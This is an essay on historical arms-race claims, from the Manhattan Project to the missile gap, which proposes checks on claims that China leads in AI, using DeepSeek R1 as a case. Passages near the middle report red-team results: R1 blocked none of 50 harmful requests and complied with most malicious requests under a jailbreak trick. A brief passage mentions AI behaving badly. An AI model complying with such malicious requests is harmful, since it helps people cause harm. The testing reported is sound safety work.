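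In early July, Szilard drafted a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the project's Chicago laboratory signed it, including all its leading physicists. Szilard then wrote a milder version to attract more people, and 70 signed it. That version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The signers explained that they had had to fear an atomic attack until recently, and that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. This explanation suggests that they were not ashamed of having believed in the danger.

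The petition never reached Truman. *Are you really in a race?* blames Byrnes, but the editors of Szilard's reminiscences, in a more detailed account, hold the army responsible. Groves received the petition on 25 July and kept it until 1 August, when he sent it to the secretary of war's office. Truman was abroad at the time. An official wrote the next year that the question had already been settled and that forwarding the petition would have served "no useful purpose".

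In 1960, Szilard criticized how the U.S. government had ended the war. U.S. News & World Report asked him whether his views had changed since 1945, and he said they had not, except that he would now put all the emphasis on the mistake of insisting that Japan surrender unconditionally. He also thought that by bombing Hiroshima, the United States had lost the moral argument it might have used to get rid of nuclear weapons.

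The Bulletin article's claim about Szilard therefore looks wrong. In his own essay, also from 2022, Belfield names Einstein and Daniel Ellsberg as the ones who spoke of their greatest mistake, so naming Szilard may have been a slip.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, gave up his work on the bomb because, he said, there was no German bomb to deter. Most later accounts rely on his 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

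Rotblat thought of a bomb early in 1939, and the idea troubled him. He recalls in *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989 and published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that he asked his former professor in Poland for advice in August 1939. The professor said he would not do such work himself but left the decision to Rotblat. After Germany overran Poland a few weeks later, Rotblat persuaded himself that a British bomb could stop Hitler from using a German one, and he began working on it in Liverpool.

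When Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944, the size of the American effort made him doubt that Germany could match it. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. By his account, James Chadwick, who led the British scientists in the project, told him that October that Germany was not working on a bomb. The date surprised the historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him, because the Alsos mission did not find the letters in Strasbourg that pointed to this until later. The date is still plausible, since British officials had reached much the same conclusion the previous winter.

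Rotblat asked to leave. An extract from his essay, which the museum publishes as *Rotblat Account*, says the security staff produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland with atomic secrets for the Soviet Union. He disproved the accusation from the dates. The intelligence chief still made him keep his reason for leaving secret, so he said he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

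Historians have questioned parts of Rotblat's account. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, believes the project pushed Rotblat out. Groves was arguing with the British over French scientists in Canada who wanted to visit their former chief, a Communist, in Paris. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing anyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Rotblat had warned that his account left out personal matters that might be important.

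Both stories could be true. Wellerstein dates the French dispute to December 1944. If Rotblat was right about October, he had already decided to leave before the dispute, which then gave Chadwick a reason to let him go. But Rotblat was recalling the October date 45 years later, so it is weak evidence.

Rotblat also gave two versions of a remark by Groves that he said had shocked him at a dinner in March 1944. In the essay, Rotblat has Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In the 1989 interview, he remembered Groves calling this one purpose of the project. If it was only one purpose, Groves could still have been sincerely afraid of Germany. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner. Norris thought the news about Germany was the more likely reason he left.

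Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### The people who stayed

After Germany's defeat, the project had no rival to race. According to CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, yet few people there asked whether the project should continue.

Rotblat talked to some of them, and the reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought that a quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but were afraid of harming their careers. He thought these were the scientists with a conscience, and that the majority were content to leave such questions to other people. That is a harsh judgment from someone who had left, but Szilard noticed something similar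 in Chicago, where hardly any chemists signed his first petition. They told him that the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than it took.

Robert Wilson, who led one of the research divisions at Los Alamos, regretted staying after Germany's defeat. Before Germany surrendered, he had organized a meeting there about what the bomb would mean for the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer came and argued that the world needed to know about the weapon before the new United Nations took shape, and Wilson went back to work. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), Wilson says he would like to think he would have left when Germany was beaten, and he cannot understand why he didn't. He explains that he knew of nobody who had suggested leaving.

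Secrecy may be part of the explanation. Rotblat had left Los Alamos over this question four months before Germany surrendered, but his colleagues heard that he left because he was worried about his wife. If he had been free to tell them the truth, Wilson would at least have known that leaving was possible.

Edward Teller is the best-known of the scientists who did not regret building the weapons. He had driven Szilard to Einstein's summer house to get the 1939 letter signed, but he refused to sign Szilard's petition in July 1945. Teller told Szilard that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. Szilard had made much the same argument to Bush 18 months earlier. Teller went on to champion the hydrogen bomb and defended that work for the rest of his life. Yet he later agreed with Szilard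 about Hiroshima, saying that the United States should have demonstrated the atomic bomb before using it on a city.

According to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 article, Groves still thought the decision to use the bomb was right, while Szilard still thought it was wrong.

### Ellsberg and the missile gap

Ellsberg had clearer grounds for saying he had been fooled. He first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, when secret estimates of Soviet missiles were at their most alarming. He worked 70-hour weeks, and he didn't join the generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 he learned that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

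The number invalidated most of the studies he had worked on. It also made him doubt that the Soviet Union was trying to conquer the world, as Hitler had tried to, because it could have built many more missiles in those years and had chosen not to. Einstein never had to revise his view of Hitler, who was as dangerous as Einstein thought, even without an atomic bomb.

Ellsberg helped shape a speech that October in which Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, let Moscow know that Washington had seen through the bluff. Correcting the error in public was also dangerous. Belfield writes that the speech came four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and that it looked like a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had already been preparing for the test, so the speech can explain only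 part of the tension.

In his 2017 memoir, Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues had been "countering an illusory threat" and had distracted themselves and others from real dangers. He called this unintentional but inexcusable. Einstein had allowed himself some justification. Ellsberg may have judged himself more harshly because he had more information. His job was to study the evidence, and the army and navy had been disputing the highest estimates all along.

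### Two AI leaders who changed position

Eric Schmidt and Dario Amodei have both moved away from simply urging the United States to go faster, but neither has said that China was not a real rival.

Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission on AI, but in 2025 he opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote that year, still recommended that the United States compete with China, for example by making more advanced chips at home. In August 2025 Schmidt and Selina Xu wrote in The New York Times that China was much less concerned than Silicon Valley with building AI that surpasses people, and was concentrating on using existing technology. This comes close to denying that China was racing for AGI. But they presented China's approach as a reason to worry, because they thought America's fixation on AGI could let China get ahead in using AI.

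Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead by expanding AI quickly and keeping chips from their adversaries. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, but he did not say he had been wrong to build AI before then. He still thought that declining to build AI could leave authoritarian powers in control of it.

Einstein's regret concerned whether Germany was racing. Schmidt and Amodei mostly raised their estimates of the danger of racing, Schmidt because a rival might react violently and Amodei because AI was improving faster and behaving badly. Opponents of a race can cite both men on the dangers of hurrying, but not as evidence that there is no Chinese competitor. Proof that Beijing has no crash program for AGI might not change Amodei's mind about slowing down, since the accident that alarmed him happened at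 an American company.

### Influence before a program and after

Belfield's advice to scientists about their power assumes that a government is unlikely to start a crash program without their advocacy and can't finish it without their work. The history supports the assumption about advocacy better than the one about work.

Even at the start, the scientists' fame gave them less influence than people often suppose. In June 1940 the head of the uranium committee dissolved an advisory group that included Szilard and Fermi, because he feared criticism from Congress if money was wasted on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. Szilard says this stopped the work for six months. Later, Harold Urey was ordered not to discuss uranium-235 with Szilard and Fermi. Szilard thought that, as a result, no American physicist could tell the government that enough uranium-235 could be obtained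 for a bomb. The British told the government instead, and the work then moved forward.

A credible claim that a bomb could be built in time therefore had more influence than Einstein's signature. Before a program exists, an expert who says "this can be done in two years" may have more influence than one who says "our rival is doing it", and experts usually know far more about what is technically possible than about what a rival is doing. Officials who hear both claims from the same person may not notice how much the evidence for them differs.

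Once the Manhattan Project was under way, it didn't depend on any particular scientist, and it continued after Rotblat left. Groves distrusted Szilard so much that in October 1942 he drafted a letter proposing to intern him for the rest of the war. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Fermi, Conant and Hans Bethe strongly opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them, and according to *Are you really in a race?* they then took part in the program anyway. Ellsberg believed that his own father, who designed factories, was the only person to leave that program in protest, though his father kept his reasons to himself.

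Many people quietly avoiding a weapons project may affect it more than one person resigning. In the 1960 interview, Szilard guessed that Hiroshima had delayed the American hydrogen bomb by five years, because many physicists lost the desire to work on weapons. His guess is hard to check, and the project also lacked a good design for much of that time. More recently, according to Belfield, opposition among AI researchers has slowed American work on autonomous weapons.

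AI researchers have at times had more bargaining power than the bomb's builders did, because they can move to a competitor and speak in public. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. But they were trying to save their company, and nobody has shown that the same threat would work as well to stop a project. Researchers' bargaining power may also be shrinking as AI does more of the work of building its successors. A company that can replace its researchers with machines, as Groves could not, has less to lose when they walk out.

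## Checks to run when told that a rival is ahead

Experts and officials have the most influence over a crash program before it starts, so that is the best time to check the claim that a rival is ahead. Six checks, taken in order, would have helped in assessing the German bomb and the missile gap. A recent AI case shows how the first four work.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. It seemed to have cost very little to train. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated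 R1 as having come out of nowhere to put China in the lead.

### 1. Restate the claim so that it could be proved wrong

The claim that China is winning the AI race is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the rival, the capability, the date and the evidence. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead. If he had instead said that Germany would have a working reactor by June 1943, officials could have asked that June whether it had one.

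The table does the same for what people said about R1.

| Loose claim | Version that could be proved wrong | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| China has taken the lead. | R1 is better than any American model. | False. R1 was about level with OpenAI's o1, released in full six weeks earlier, and OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3. |
| DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost Americans billions. | Developing R1 cost $6 million in all. | False. The figure covered only the final training of an earlier model. |
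| American chip controls leak. | DeepSeek trained R1 on chips it could not legally buy. | Not shown. It used Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls and could sell to China until late 2023. |
| Beijing is racing for AGI. | The Chinese state ordered or paid for R1. | Not shown. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. |

The cost figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. The report had been public for a month when the stock market fell. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and trial runs. It later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The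 $5.576 million and $500 million figures could both be right, because the first covers a single training run and the second covers the company's hardware.

This check fails if people keep changing the claim as evidence comes in, for example from "China is ahead" to "China will soon be ahead", but still demand the same policy.

### 2. Give the claim to people who do not run or profit from the program

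In the autumn of 1943 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had Groves take over foreign intelligence on atomic weapons, which several agencies had been handling with little coordination. Groves was now responsible for both building the American bomb and judging how close Germany was to one. This had advantages, since his staff knew what a bomb required and fewer people had to learn the secret. But a report that Germany had no serious program would have weakened the original case for his own program.

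There is no good evidence that Groves distorted the intelligence. Bush had overestimated Germany's progress before Groves took the job, and the Alsos mission, which Groves created, found that Germany was less advanced than the Americans had thought. Britain's more accurate estimate also came partly from an insider, Michael Perrin, who helped run the British atomic project, though by then Britain had far less money at stake. Groves's double role is a reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't fully explain the American mistake.

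A panel of outside reviewers also needs at least one member who doubts that the rival is ahead. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, write a competing estimate of Soviet aims. None of them ran a weapons program, but the organizers had chosen people who already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet Union. When Team B found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway.

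Many of those who judged R1 had something to gain. Dario Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older for less money, though not nearly as little as people were saying. That was a useful correction, but he ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls.

People with less at stake could test R1 themselves because its weights were public, and they quickly found that it was a strong model with weak safeguards. Within days it was near the top of a popular ranking based on users' votes. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave it 50 harmful requests, and it blocked none of them.

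The US government's testing center, CAISI, published its results at the end of September 2025. It compared R1, an updated R1 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 with American models:

- The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.

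These results are good evidence against a Chinese lead in September. They are weaker evidence about January, because the American models included GPT-5, which came out in August. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof of American dominance, so the government was not neutral either. But outsiders could repeat many of the tests, which is a better safeguard than trusting anyone's motives.

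A review is probably failing if it always ends by recommending more money or power for the people who carried it out.

### 3. Name in advance what would change the estimate

In 1943, American officials treated German physics articles as a trick and the lack of spy reports as a sign of secrecy. They could do this because nobody had written down beforehand what evidence to expect if Germany had no bomb program.

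Suppose an analyst gives Beijing a 20 percent chance of starting a crash program for AGI this year. The analyst thinks that Chinese companies would visibly pool their best chips in half of the cases with a program, and in 5 percent of those without one. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of seeing pooled chips is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

If the companies pool their chips, the estimate should rise to 0.10/0.14, or about 71 percent. If the year passes and they haven't, it should fall to 0.10/0.86, or about 12 percent. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 20 percent. An analyst who would raise the estimate if the companies pooled their chips therefore has to lower it, at least slightly, if they don't.

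A better Chinese model next year would be a poor indicator of a crash program, because Chinese companies would release one either way. DeepSeek's R1 was a good reason to think better of Chinese engineers, but it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of what the Chinese government had ordered.

The American and Chinese governments both found support for their existing policies in the Nvidia chips used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. Liu and Widder compared official texts with online discussions in the two countries and found that American officials treated R1 as evidence that chip controls were leaking and needed tightening, while Xinhua's articles said the controls had failed and China should rely on itself. American officials could also have cited a weak Chinese model as proof that the controls worked. To use R1 as a test of the controls, they needed to say before its release how good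 a model DeepSeek could build if the controls were working as intended.

It is a bad sign when every new piece of evidence raises the estimate.

### 4. Record dissent and release corrections

An agreed estimate can hide a serious disagreement. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The secret estimate recorded the bureau's dissent, but the public version left it out. The 1961 estimate that corrected the belief in a missile gap was also secret.

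Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting technical staff on an AGI project raise safety complaints anonymously through a representative. The project would have to resolve the complaints instead of just filing them. She also wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. The same arrangement could protect an analyst who doubts that there is a race.

There was plenty of dissent about R1. Engineers on the Chinese website Zhihu cheered the model but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software, a detail that didn't fit the story of Chinese independence. In the United States the corrections were much slower than the policies:

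- In late January 2025 the leaders of a House committee on China cited DeepSeek in calling for limits on the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could then sell there.
- In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking.
- In April the House committee published a report accusing Nvidia of designing chips to get around the controls. The government stopped H20 sales the same month, then allowed them again in July.
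- According to Liu and Widder, American officials also used efficient Chinese models to argue for more energy and faster construction of data centers.

The government had changed its chip policy twice before it published any tests of R1. Some of these policies may have been sensible anyway. A country can have good reasons to restrict chips even if its rival is behind, but then officials should give those reasons.

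You can check whether corrections are working by asking people who repeated the original claim whether they have heard that it was wrong. If few have, the correction has failed, even if it is accurate.

### 5. Fix review dates and conditions for slowing down

Nobody had to show at each step of the Manhattan Project that Germany was still a threat. A review scheduled in advance for the winter of 1943–44, when most of the money was still unspent, would have forced American leaders either to answer the British estimate or to justify the bomb on the basis of the war with Japan.

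Hastings-Woodhouse suggests several triggers for reports on a government AGI project. Some reports would come at regular intervals, such as every quarter, some whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and some after increases in effective compute (the combined effect of chips and algorithms). In 2025, OpenAI's own rules called for new safety tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. She would set the threshold for a report well below the threshold for a pause, to give leaders time to think.

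She also wants Congress to give a board legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. Developers would have to show before each stage that it was safe to continue. Similarly, funding justified by a race could lapse unless officials show by a set date that the rival is still racing. Stopping and starting a large program every quarter would waste money, so it makes sense to hold the main reviews before major commitments, such as a new set of data centers.

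A project can also continue after its original purpose is gone because people find a new purpose for it. By April 1945 Groves was justifying the bomb as a way to win the war sooner. That may have been a good reason, but building the bomb for that reason was a different decision from the one Roosevelt had made. If officials give a new reason for a program at a review, they should have to make the case for it from the beginning.

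### 6. Talk to the rival

One check is to talk to the rival's officials, since only they know for certain what they have ordered. They may lie, but their questions can show what they fear. Talks can also correct false beliefs about one's own program that might otherwise provoke them to start a program themselves.

People can prepare for talks in the middle of an arms race. *Are you really in a race?* notes that three important books on arms control came out in 1961, while the missile gap was collapsing. Many members of the Harvard and MIT seminar behind this work later joined the government and contributed to the nuclear agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The two governments had also set up a direct emergency line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

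The United States and China agreed on something similar for AI during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which both describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a channel for incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

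CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But the announcements left out how the AI channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

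Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejecting any drift toward global governance or "a globalist scheme of control". The announced terms include no inspections and no limits on training.

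Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

The Chinese accounts do not confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's fuller Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm goods and energy. Neither account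 mentions the dialogue or the incident channel.

Bessent may have described a real understanding that Xinhua left out. It would extend a narrower understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. The two governments describe the same meeting so differently that outsiders should not yet count on the agreement.

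Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures between the leaders but no settlement of the dispute over export controls.

Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could buy with a license, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind. A government in a desperate hurry to reach AGI would probably buy every good chip it could get, so the small orders are some evidence against a crash program. But they might also reflect the license terms or a fear of depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

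The dialogue could provide more such evidence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If Chinese testers check carefully whether a model can do AI research by itself, their government probably takes self-improving AI seriously. China could learn how Americans decide a model is too dangerous to release, and whether Washington is planning its own crash program.

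The incident channel will probably reveal less. A government that reports an accident with an unreleased model also shows what the model can do, so both sides have a reason not to report one. A lack of reports would therefore not prove that there had been no accidents.

### Deception, gaming and lack of time

The most obvious objection is that a rival can lie, as the Soviet Union did about biological weapons. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo by Kratsios accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. If the accusation is true, there is little reason to trust Chinese assurances.

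That is a strong argument against relying on talks alone, so they come last, after the other evidence. Negotiators can also test the rival's honesty by asking some questions to which they already know the answers. A rival may exaggerate its strength, as Khrushchev did, so an official who suspects a bluff has no reason to assume that the rival is always stronger than it seems.

A rival may learn which signs analysts are watching and hide them. Using several signs makes this harder. If a rival has an even chance of hiding each of four signs, and these chances are independent, it has about a 6 percent chance of hiding all four (0.5⁴). But they may not be independent, because one capable security service could hide all the signs. Analysts can also keep their exact list secret, though a rival might still guess it. Depositing a dated copy with a congressional committee would prevent analysts from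 quietly changing the list later.

The objection that checks take time is strongest in a very close race. A two-week review takes up little more than 1 percent of a three-year program, but about 15 percent of a three-month lead. But urgent warnings can travel faster than ordinary reports. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

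Officials can also take cheap or reversible steps while they check, as Roosevelt did in October 1941 when he approved research but not production. Better security for AI companies would be worthwhile whether or not China is racing. If someone is stealing a model's weights, the company should stop the theft before holding a review.

A crash program for AGI would rarely be too urgent to wait for these checks. Two years after the US–China Commission recommended such a program, Congress still had not created it. The first four checks on R1 would have taken a few weeks at most, and much of the evidence was public before the alarm began.
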